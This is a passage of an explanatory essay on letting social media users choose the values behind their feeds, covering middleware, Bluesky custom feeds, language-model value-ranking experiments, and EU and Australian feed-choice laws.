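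Fukuyama replied that large platforms should keep removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime, and leave political content to middleware. He conceded that the line between political and non-political content was hard to draw when even mask-wearing had become political. By then, he thought only the milder versions of middleware were politically feasible. Bluesky divides the work similarly, with other services built on top of its own moderation. This arrangement makes independent feeds much cheaper to run, but leaves some of the most important decisions with the company.

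Keller's last objection was about privacy. A user can give a middleware company permission to see their own posts, but not a cousin's private photographs. Fukuyama's group proposed that middleware shouldn't see friends' private posts. Keller thought this would protect friends' privacy but make middleware much less useful on Facebook. She cited data in which the average user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom had public profiles, so a provider might miss posts from more than 80 per cent of a user's friends. On Twitter, only about 13 per cent of posts were private.

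A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation responds with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", that privacy depends on who shares information with whom and for what purpose. On this view, it might be acceptable for a service to read the cousin's post to decide where it belongs in a relative's feed, but not to sell advertisers what it learned. Someone would still have to enforce that distinction. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app that collected information about its users' friends. Bluesky largely avoids the problem because its feeds use public posts, but for the same reason its success is little evidence of what would happen on networks where people mostly share with friends.

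### Feeds for people who agree

People might also use middleware to avoid anyone who disagrees with them. Fukuyama told ProMarket that believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory would probably choose a QAnon filter. He thought the government had no right to stop them, and hoped that such theories would stay in a small corner of the internet once large platforms no longer spread them to millions. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan (2021) supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. By his account, they accused him of dismissing the danger from people who use open forums to manipulate debate or drive marginalised groups out.

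Whether custom feeds separate people by opinion probably depends on how they select posts. A feed that collects every post containing the word "immigration" may show readers several sides of the argument, while one that accepts posts only from a chosen list of accounts can leave one side out completely. Keyword feeds can also bring strangers together. The maker of a board game feed told Zhou and colleagues that people who had never heard of the feed could join its community just by mentioning the game. Most of the feeds in the interviews were about hobbies, fandoms or professions, where political sorting matters less.

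Researchers have found some evidence of political division on Bluesky. Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet studied about five million of its users up to May 2024 and found that most shared news from centre-left sources, but those who discussed Israel and Palestine formed two clusters of like-minded people. This doesn't show that custom feeds divided them, since people also choose whom to follow and may have joined Bluesky because they disliked X's politics. Zhou and colleagues tried to classify feeds with a language model but couldn't draw meaningful conclusions, partly because many feeds had no description and few recent posts.

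An experiment like the one on X could test the effect more directly. Researchers could randomly assign some volunteers to use political feeds of their choice and others to use Discover, then compare what they saw and how they felt about their political opponents. Even if custom feeds increase sorting, banning them might do more harm, because a government would have to decide which groups could gather around a shared interest.

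### Choosing values or choosing an authority

Choosing a feed gives users less direct control over its values than some experimental systems, which let people set the value weights themselves. Someone may subscribe to a medical feed because they think medicine matters, but the feed's maker decides which posts count as medical. One interviewee allowed posts about Israel bombing hospitals because they were medically relevant, while recognising that some readers might be offended. Makers said they often acted on readers' suggestions but made the final decision themselves.

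Subscribers often can't check how a feed's maker chooses posts. The rules are public for feeds built with some tools, but for most feeds subscribers can see only a description and the posts. To demonstrate the risk, one maker changed a joke feed overnight into one about trans rights while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to promote their own agenda without telling its readers.

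Publishing the exact rules would make such changes easier to spot but would also let spammers see which keywords to add to their posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing users examples of what a feed includes and leaves out. Bluesky could also notify subscribers when a feed's owner or rules change.

A feed maker has authority over readers, but much less than Musk has over X's users, because readers can drop a feed in seconds and keep their account, followers and posts. If the maker of a simple feed adds too many advertisements, someone else can copy its keywords and offer the same feed without them. A personalised feed is harder to replace, because a rival would need comparable data and engineering skill. Leaving Bluesky itself is also harder in practice than in theory while one company holds nearly all the data.

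Choosing between feed makers comes close to choosing values when readers can see what each feed favours and have tried some alternatives. People who have only ever opened Discover haven't made that choice. Readers' freedom to leave a feed also doesn't help people who don't use it. A feed can collect someone's posts without their knowledge, and if its readers start harassing that person, he or she can't remove the feed from their apps and has to hope that Bluesky's moderators will step in.

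## Experiments in ranking posts by chosen values

A Bluesky user who wants a kinder feed has to find someone who makes one. Researchers have been testing a more direct method, in which a language model scores each post for a named value and software sorts the feed by score. The researchers chose the value in the first experiments, but users chose it in most of the later ones.

### Demoting hostile politics

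In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues built the kind of ranking that Bernstein and colleagues had called for. They started with a measure of anti-democratic attitudes from political science. Its eight parts are partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, social distrust, social distance, and a biased view of politically disputed facts.

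In their first experiment, people scored a prepared set of political posts by hand. The researchers then showed 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans different versions of a feed made from these posts, or no feed. Compared with ranking by engagement, demoting high-scoring posts reduced partisan animosity by d = 0.25, and replacing them reduced it by d = 0.20. Participants engaged with the altered feeds as much as with the engagement-ranked one and rated the experience about as highly.

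The figure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a d of 0.25, which is a small effect, would be a difference of 5 degrees. If the answers also followed a bell curve, the average person with the feed with demoted posts would feel less animosity than about 60 per cent of the people with the ordinary feed.

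Jia and colleagues next turned the eight parts into instructions for the language model GPT-4. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with those of the human coders, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the final experiment, 558 people saw feeds that used the model's scores, and demotion again reduced partisan animosity by d = 0.25. The model could therefore replace the coders without weakening the effect. But these were prepared feeds of political posts, and most people's own feeds would contain far fewer posts for such a ranking to demote.

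### The same measure on live X feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the measure on people's own feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025. In the summer of 2024, before the American presidential election, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For you" feed on X. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then changed some participants' feeds for the next seven.

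A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes and gave it a point for each one it expressed. The software flagged posts with at least four points. About 11 per cent of the posts people saw before the changes began would have been flagged. One experiment, with 727 people, pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the number of flagged posts people saw by 91 per cent. The other, with 529 people, added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised that number by 23 per cent. The table compares each treatment with an unchanged feed and gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

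| Outcome (scale of 0 to 100) | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

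Piccardi and colleagues compare two degrees to about three years of the long rise in hostility between American parties. The intervals for the first row almost reach zero, so the lasting effect could be tiny. Changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. The results are more credible because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions and the researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Also, 74 per cent of participants hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

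These findings are compatible with the earlier experiments on X and Facebook, in which changing the whole ranking had no detectable effect on partisan animosity. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post, and in the first experiment they changed it drastically.

They found no significant effect on engagement either, and suggest that a platform could adopt the ranking with little harm to its business. The evidence for that suggestion is weaker. People whose feeds had fewer flagged posts visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 for the others, and reshared 0.46 per cent of posts, compared with 0.74 per cent. Either difference could be due to chance in a study of 727 people. But if the 3 per cent fall in visits were real, it would matter to a company, as Facebook's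 "bad for the world" tests showed.

The participants agreed to take part but had no say in what counted as anti-democratic, and parts of the measure are open to dispute. For example, someone may oppose a compromise with the other party on principle. A post that did only this would score one point and stay where it was, because the software demotes only posts that score four or more. However, opposition to cooperation was one of three attitudes in people's feeds that predicted colder feelings by the end of the study, along with partisan animosity and biased views of disputed facts. If platforms removed the most disputable parts to make the measure fairer, it might work less well.

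### Sliders for nineteen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users choose which values to rank posts by. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which describes 19 values that people in many cultures recognise, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as caring does with achievement.

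The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1 by moving a slider, and the software combines the two:

post score = Σ (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

For example, one post might be about neighbours cooking for a family after a fire. The model gives it 5 for caring, 1 for tradition and 0 for achievement. Another post, in which a woman announces her promotion and thanks her parents, gets 2 for caring, 2 for tradition and 6 for achievement. The table shows how two readers' weights would rank the two posts.

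| Reader | Caring | Tradition | Achievement | Score of the fire post | Score of the promotion post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5 + 0.5 + 0 = 5.5 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 + 0 + 0 = 1.25 | 0.5 + 0 + 6 = 6.5 |

This is the same kind of weighted sum that companies use, except that the user sets the weights. One odd result is that the formula favours posts that touch on many values. If a reader gives caring, responsibility and equality a weight of 1 each, a post that scores 3 on all of them gets 9 points and beats a post that scores 6 on caring alone. The model also gives 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it. A reader who turns up tolerance will therefore see more tolerant posts, but a post attacking tolerance won't rank below a neutral one, such as a weather forecast, unless it expresses some other value that the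 reader has turned down.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then showed them pairs of 20-post feeds made from their own X feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They identified feeds ranked by caring 89.7 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity" (not upsetting or harming other people).

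In the second experiment, 250 people moved the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their own feed 72.6 per cent of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5 per cent of the time. Extra sliders made little further difference, but people who use several can evidently only just detect the results. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feeds, not whether they preferred them or would keep using them.

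Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also studied 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. In X's ranking, values with a personal focus were more than twice as strong as those with a social focus, and pleasure and novelty were the strongest. This supports Bernstein and colleagues' argument that engagement ranking favours the individual user's enjoyment. However, pleasure and novelty were among the three values on which GPT-4o was less reliable than a single human rater. The participants' own settings boosted values concerned with the welfare of others most, and the resulting order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's.

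### A library of 78 values

A list of nineteen values may leave out the one a person cares about. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a browser extension for X with a library of 78 values. They gathered 145 values from six published lists, including the one by Stray and colleagues, then dropped those they couldn't use and merged those that often appeared in the same posts. Users turn values up or down, and the extension reorders about 70 posts at a time, which takes five to ten seconds.

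Ten of the 12 people who tried both the full library of values and a single list preferred the library. In a larger test, 257 people used one or the other for ten minutes. Those with the library often raised the weight of "knowledge, informativeness" and "usefulness", and 43 per cent lowered the weight of "collectivism". Such choices depend on which values are offered. People who had only a list containing "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, but people with the whole library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think they replaced it with more specific values such as compassion and broad-mindedness. That may be so, but a platform could also lengthen the list to get users to give equality less weight.

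The library also left out some values, such as diversity of content, because the system scores posts one at a time and no single post can be diverse. A society might want people to see several sides of an argument, or to get some news along with their entertainment, but these are properties of a whole feed or of many people's feeds together. Weighting individual posts can't ensure them unless the software also checks the mix of posts.

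Kolluri and colleagues currently decide which values go into the library and how to define them. They suggest either a committee that reviews new values or an open system in which anyone can add one that follows the rules. The committee would have some of the power that platforms have now, and the open system could leave users with thousands of values to search through.

### Interviews and reminders

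Sliders depend on people knowing what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that when people describe the feed they want, they often leave out things that matter to them, because they don't foresee which posts their description will let in. The researchers asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed. Some then answered questions from a language model, GPT-5, and the rest revised their description with written guidance. Software used the descriptions to build feeds from Bluesky posts.

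One person wanted to know what was happening in "my community". The interviewer asked which area this meant, the person said north-east Ohio, and the new feed had more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed made after the interview to the one made from their first description, 29 per cent preferred the first and 23 per cent had no preference. Written guidance made no clear difference. Some people found their interview feed repetitive because they had specified so much that few suitable posts were left.

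The interview also influences the answers. Participants often repeated the model's suggestions and sometimes copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues accept that people form some of their preferences during the conversation, and recommend presenting suggestions as provisional. It would be hard to tell an interviewer that helps people discover their values from one that steers them, especially if a company with something to sell had designed the questions.

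People may also change their minds or forget that they adjusted anything. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, say this is why separate settings pages go unused. Their extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video service, instead asks people for their reactions while they watch. For instance, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may ask whether they want to avoid such clips. It then removes and inserts videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations.

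In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who received prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while those who had to take the initiative did so 0.14 times. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with prompts and 20.3 per cent without. The sample is tiny, but the large difference in how often people refined their preferences suggests that people can have a control and almost never use it.

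### What people say and what they click

Sliders and interviews record stated preferences, and platforms could argue that people don't watch what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on what happens if a feed follows stated preferences, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the same user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which set each post came from.

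The posts that Twitter's algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), partisanship (0.24) and hostility to the other side (0.24) than the chronological posts. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Yet users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. This weakens the claim that engagement ranking simply gives people what they want, since these users had already chosen whom to follow and the algorithm added hostility to their feeds.

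Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each user made up of the posts that user said they valued most. These feeds had less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side, but they may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's own politics.

Removing hostile posts can make a feed calmer but more one-sided. Suppose ten political posts include six from a reader's own side, two of them hostile, and four from the other side, three of them hostile. If the reader rejects every hostile post, four posts remain from their own side and one from the other. Hostile posts fall from half the feed to none, while their own side's share rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether civil peace or hearing from opponents matters more, and one reader's ratings can't settle that for everyone else.

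A smaller study found no such narrowing. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and recorded what they engaged with. They then asked each person to divide ten coins among similar posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more.

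Twenty of them then ranked 15 posts for an imaginary person: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by engagement did, and had a similar mix of left and right. They resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for basing people's feeds on what they say they want. Kim and colleagues selected only people whose behaviour didn't match their words, though this excluded just four of the 38 eligible people. The inventory was politically mixed by design. The most important weakness is that participants were choosing for somebody else. A person who puts fact-checks at the top of a stranger's feed may not want them at the top of their own. The 806 Twitter users rated posts from their own accounts, so their tilt towards their own side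 is a better guide to what ordinary users would choose.

Neither kind of preference is the true one. Viewing time and people's answers are both hard to interpret, and people may give coins to a serious newspaper only because they want to look serious. A feed could use both, for instance by counting clicks only where they agree with what the person has said. It would also have to let people change their answers, since otherwise it would keep ranking posts by goals they had given up.

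### What remains untested

Nobody has yet studied what happens when people use such a feed for months. The experiments with sliders and interviews took a single session, Compass ran for ten days, and Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurements the day after a week of changed feeds. People might keep feeling warmer towards their opponents, or they might get used to the new feed and feel as they did before. Kolluri and colleagues wonder whether users would eventually go back to engagement ranking. If they did after a fair trial, platforms would have a better argument for engagement ranking than clicks alone.

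The samples were also small and consisted mostly of paid Americans. Participants had to use a computer, because phone apps generally don't allow extensions like these. People who install research software for $5 and move every slider may differ from those who casually check X on their phones.

The largest gap in these experiments is the effect on other people. When a participant changed their feed, their friends and the people whose posts they read kept using the ordinary one. If everybody demoted hostile posts, politicians might write fewer of them, just as parties wrote more when Facebook rewarded them in 2018, and the total effect would be larger than two degrees. But if only gentle people demoted them, the angriest users could be left arguing with one another and become angrier. Nobody has measured the loss that one person's hostile feed causes to others, which was 0.02 units in the example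 of the 100 people.

Experiments have so far tested only whether choosing a feed's values benefits the user who chooses. Researchers could find out how it affects other people by changing the feeds of whole towns or groups of friends, then surveying both the people who used the new feed and those around them who didn't.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose that, in the meantime, a platform could let people raise or lower a value only within a range based on other users' feeds, so that nobody could completely mute the values they disagree with. This resembles a shared limit on the hostile feed, and somebody would have to decide how wide to make the range.

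### The language model as a decider

Even when users set every weight, a language model scores each post for the values it expresses. In tests, these scores were fairly close to human ratings. Alexandria's model matched people's judgments of whether a value was present 81.2 per cent of the time, in a check covering 12 of the 78 values. On a scale from 0 to 2, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.45, compared with 0.61 for a single human rater. GPT-4o's scores for Schwartz's values were also slightly closer to the average than a single rater's, differing by 0.95 compared with 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 6.

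But the average rating may be wrong. If four raters take a post as a joke and the fifth, who belongs to the group it mocks, takes it as contempt, a model that matches the average will rate it closer to the view of the four. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the model is given a post's text, images and links, but not who wrote it, which can change the meaning. When members of minority groups have quoted the abuse they receive, moderators have mistaken their posts for hate speech, and a model could repeat the error on every feed at once.

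A model that is accurate overall can also be politically slanted. Suppose it wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless posts by one party's supporters and 60 of 1,000 by the other's. It would classify 96 per cent of these posts correctly but wrongly demote one side's posts three times as often. Earlier research has found that popular models tend to reflect Western values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues couldn't tell whether theirs did, because there is no correct list of the values in a post to check the model's answers against. Developers could at least publish separate error rates for each party, dialect and country.

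The companies that supply the models also gain some power over the feeds. The studies by Jia, Jahanbakhsh, Kolluri and Popowski and their colleagues all used models from OpenAI. If OpenAI updated a model so that it scored religious posts lower for tradition, those posts would sink in the feeds of people who had asked for tradition, even if no one had moved a slider. Someone who can instruct a model to find partisan animosity can also change the instructions to find "positive energy" instead, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that governments or platforms could use their method to force values on people.

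Letting users choose between several models, or run one on their own computer, could give them more control. Running it themselves would also avoid sending their feeds to another company. Compass lets people correct the software when it is wrong about whether a video fits their preferences. But a correction changes only that person's feed, so an author whose posts the model keeps misclassifying would have to rely on each reader to notice and correct the error.

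## Off switches and topic controls on large platforms

Experimental systems that let people choose how much weight their feed gives to different values have mostly run in browser extensions, for a few hundred volunteers at a time. The phone apps that most people use offer much simpler choices. Some companies let users name topics they want to see more or less of, and some laws require companies to offer a feed without personalised ranking.

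### Topic controls on Instagram and Threads

In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the United States for Reels, its short videos. It shows users a list of topics that the software predicts will interest them. They can ask for more or less of a topic, or type in one that isn't on the list. This lets people correct wrong guesses, so someone who watched several videos about divorce for a friend's sake can ask to see fewer of them.

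Threads, Meta's microblogging service, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026. A user writes a public post that begins with those words and asks for more or fewer posts about a topic, such as basketball. The request changes the user's feed for three days, so keeping it going for a year would take about 122 posts. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Because the posts are public, strangers can see when someone asks for less about gambling or miscarriage.

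Neither control lets users change what the ranking score rewards. Suppose Instagram responded to a request for more gardening by raising the scores of all gardening videos by half. A pruning guide that scored 0.20 would score 0.30, and a video of neighbours screaming over a hedge would go from 0.40 to 0.60. The user would see more gardening, but the argument would still rank above the guide. Threads accepts requests in ordinary words, so a user could ask for kinder posts, but Meta decides how its software interprets "kinder". Neither control turns off advertising, and Meta still earns more when users stay longer.

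A company's controls may also do less than their labels suggest. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky used data from 22,722 volunteers to test whether YouTube kept recommending videos similar to ones the volunteers had rejected. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43 per cent of the unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29 per cent, the dislike button 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube replied that it didn't intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That concern is reasonable, but the company was overruling some users' requests for the sake of a shared value without saying so on the buttons.

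Companies can also withdraw the choices they offer. Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one in 2016 and didn't bring back a chronological option until 2022. Even then, the app opened on the ranked feed.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Article 27 requires all but small companies to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use, and why some criteria matter more than others. It doesn't require them to publish the weights, which X did in August 2026. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to change their choice at any time through a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

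Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Article 38 doesn't apply to smaller services, and Article 27 doesn't require a platform to offer more than one way of ordering a feed. China has required platforms to let users turn off personalisation since 2022.

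A feed without profiling can still include posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it said the "For You" feed would show videos popular locally and around the world. A feed like this can still rank posts by the company's values. In the earlier example of the angry argument and the local news explainer, the software could apply the same weights, 1 for a reply and 0.2 for a "worth my time" rating, to the likely reactions of an average user instead of a particular reader. If the argument has a 0.15 chance of a reply and a 0.35 chance of a good rating, it scores 0.22. If the explainer's chances are 0.04 and 0.50, it scores 0.14, so the feed would still favour arguments even though the company had stopped profiling the reader.

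The Act also gives public authorities some influence over the values in feeds. Articles 34 and 35 make the largest platforms assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public debate and public health, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. European users can turn off profiling, but they can't opt out of ranking changes that a platform makes to reduce these risks.

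### A choice that didn't last

Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled feed when a user closed and reopened them or moved to another section. Someone who opened Instagram eight times a day would have had to choose the feed without profiling 2,920 times a year.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in Amsterdam for automatically returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen a different one. It wanted a quick decision because the Netherlands was holding an election on 29 October 2025 and many people would be getting political news from their feeds. On 2 October, the court ruled that Meta was breaking the Digital Services Act. It held that a choice that doesn't last conflicts with the law's aim of giving people real control over the information they see. It also treated the automatic return as a "dark pattern",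 a design that manipulates people or makes it hard for them to choose freely. Article 25 of the Act prohibits such designs.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach and to preserve users' choices. If it missed the deadline, Meta would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. It argued that it had already changed its systems to comply, and that the European Commission and regulators should handle such questions for the whole EU, rather than individual national courts.

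Meta's argument has some merit, since courts in 27 countries could each require a different design. But the Act had applied to Meta for two years by then, and a ruling on the resetting feeds came only after a private group sued. Meta also had a commercial reason not to hurry, because in the 2020 election experiments, people whom researchers moved to chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. The ruling was provisional, but it shows how easily a company can follow the wording of a rule about choice while making the choice tiresome to use.

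### Australia's switch

On 25 November 2026, Australia's parliament passed a law called the Digital Duty of Care, which takes effect a year later. The House of Representatives approved it 97 to 43 and the Senate 36 to 23, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his communications minister, Anika Wells, announced the main change for users in September. In *My feed, My Way*, they explain that platforms will have to notify new and existing users over 16 and ask what they want in their default feed. Users can choose personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. Children under 16 don't get the choice because Australia already bars them from many social media services.

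The Australian option is more specific than the European rule. It is a following feed, whereas a feed of generally popular videos would satisfy Article 38. Australia also wants platforms to ask people directly instead of waiting for them to find a setting. Wells says companies must respect the answer, which should rule out an app that resets the choice overnight.

The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), left out much of the detail and let the minister decide which services must offer which "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends. Information Age reports that such tools are mandatory under the law as passed. A minister could use a power like this to require something better than an on-off switch, such as sliders for values, but a future minister could also replace a useful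 tool with a weaker one.

The switch is also hard to put into legal language, as the draft's definition of a "recommender feature" shows. Under the draft, a service had such a feature if it could use any information associated with a user's account to select material and show it to that user. Read literally, this would cover a following feed too, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account.

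### Harms that the state defines

The same law requires companies to provide a safe online environment. The September draft required them to do this "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in it the government divided the material people needed protection from into two lists.

One list applied to everybody and included child sexual abuse, threats of violence, support for terrorist organisations, and encouragement of suicide, illegal drug use or any criminal offence. The other covered material harmful to children, such as pornography, bullying, encouragement of eating disorders, and anything that "encourages or promotes hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality". Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) confirms that these words about women are in the final law but describes them as a ban. In the draft, and in Albanese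 and Wells's announcement, the duty was to protect people under 18 from such material.

*Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) reports that the final version explains "hostile attitudes" more fully. The term covers material that depicts hatred of women or presents them as inferior, or that promotes violence, abuse, exclusion or the denial of women's rights. That includes a video telling boys to hit their girlfriends, but presumably not a joke about a female politician's speech. A sermon arguing that only men should be priests is harder to classify, because it defends excluding women from a job but many believers wouldn't call it hostile.

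Rawls's distinction helps explain the difficulty. A government can defend women's equal rights as citizens without imposing a view of what is valuable in life as a whole, but it comes much closer to imposing one if its officials judge religious teaching about priests or family life. Companies may remove both violent videos and sermons on these subjects from teenagers' feeds, because they risk a fine for leaving up the wrong thing.

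Adults can stop software from ranking what they see by choosing the following feed, but the state still sets limits on that feed. For example, the draft's wording could have covered a post in which an activist they follow urges people to block a road, if blocking it is an offence. The user does not decide whether such a post counts as harmful.

The draft also required companies to assess their own risks in writing at least once a year, and before any change that could create new risks. They had to identify which content and design features could cause harm, who might be affected, what they would do about it and how well they expected that to work. Goel reports that under the final law, companies must send their assessments to regulators. A similar rule in 2018 would have made Facebook write down the risks of rewarding comments before it changed its feed. It might not have prevented the harm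 to political debate, though, because neither list includes harsher campaigning.

A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 5 per cent of its global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of A$200 billion, the maximum would be A$10 billion. The government had proposed only the fixed amount, but added the percentage in a deal with the Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate. The Greens also won users the right to sue platforms themselves, so an Australian group could go to court without waiting for a regulator, as Bits of Freedom did.

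### The arguments over the Australian law

Albanese presented the switch as a transfer of power from companies to users: "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control." In a transcript published by the Australian Government, Wells told reporters that the choice should belong to Australians and not to "big tech". She compared the safety duties to standards for cars, food and toys. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), a government summary, says an official review had found that the existing rules hadn't kept up with changes online.

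The opposition thinks the law gives the government control. In a statement on the September draft, *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia objected that politicians would gain power over lawful speech, news and political debate. Its leader, Angus Taylor, later told parliament that the bill was "a blank check for political censorship". He promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

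Albanese is right about the switch, and the opposition has a point about the duty of care. The September draft let the minister, Wells, add new kinds of harmful material to either list. She had to consider advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the independent regulator, but didn't have to follow it. Under the draft, companies had to weigh the cost and the effect on privacy when deciding which precautions were reasonable, but it didn't mention freedom of expression. After the criticism, Wells reduced her own powers in a revised bill, as The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) reports.

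Industry mostly objected to the law's vagueness. Daily Maverick reports that companies such as Meta and Google broadly supported protecting children, but that most tech firms opposed giving officials discretion over what counts as harmful. DIGI, which represents internet companies, said businesses still didn't know how to comply. The American ambassador, David Brat, warned that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and large fines would "push platforms to censor lawful speech". He also objected on commercial grounds, saying the law would burden American companies more than their competitors.

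These objectors have reasons to exaggerate, but their prediction that companies will remove too much is plausible. Chinese companies do this when rules are vague and penalties are large. In Australia, though, companies can challenge the regulator in independent courts, newspapers can report bad decisions, and voters can elect a party that has promised to repeal the law. A user whose post disappears has less protection, because a company afraid of a fine may decide that one post isn't worth a court case.

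DIGI also objected to the regulator's power to use fake accounts to investigate platforms, which it said raised serious privacy issues. Limits on what investigators may collect would help address those issues. But everyone's feed is different, so a regulator that could only read a company's own reports would find it hard to check whether the switch worked. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that whoever checks an algorithm should be able to "open it up and test it".

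Passing a law also doesn't guarantee it will work. The Standard cites data from the parental control software company Qustodio, which showed in August 2026 that Australians under 16 were using apps such as Instagram and TikTok more, despite the ban.

### How many people would switch

The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many people use their unprofiled feeds, so there is little evidence on uptake. In the experiment on X's feeds, 24 per cent of participants were already using the chronological feed, though the share among all users may differ.

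In a 2025 six-country survey, about one in five people reportedly said they would switch recommendations off. That is close to the figure for X, but saying yes in a survey is easier than finding a setting, and people in the Compass trial almost never adjusted their feeds without a prompt.

The default therefore matters a lot. Suppose 20 of 100 users want a following feed, 30 want a ranked one and the other 50 will keep the default. For the table, suppose also that everyone with a preference finds the switch.

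| What the app does | Users with a following feed | Users with a ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the ranked feed | 20 | 80 |
| Starts with the following feed | 70 | 30 |
| Makes everyone choose | 20 to 70 | 30 to 80 |

People's preferences are the same in the first two rows, but the following feed has 50 more users in the second. A company could cite the first row as proof that people love its ranking, and a government could cite the second as proof that they hate it. Both would be counting the 50 people who don't mind either feed as if they had a preference. If the switch were hard to find and only half of the people who wanted the following feed reached it, the number using that feed in the first row would fall to 10.

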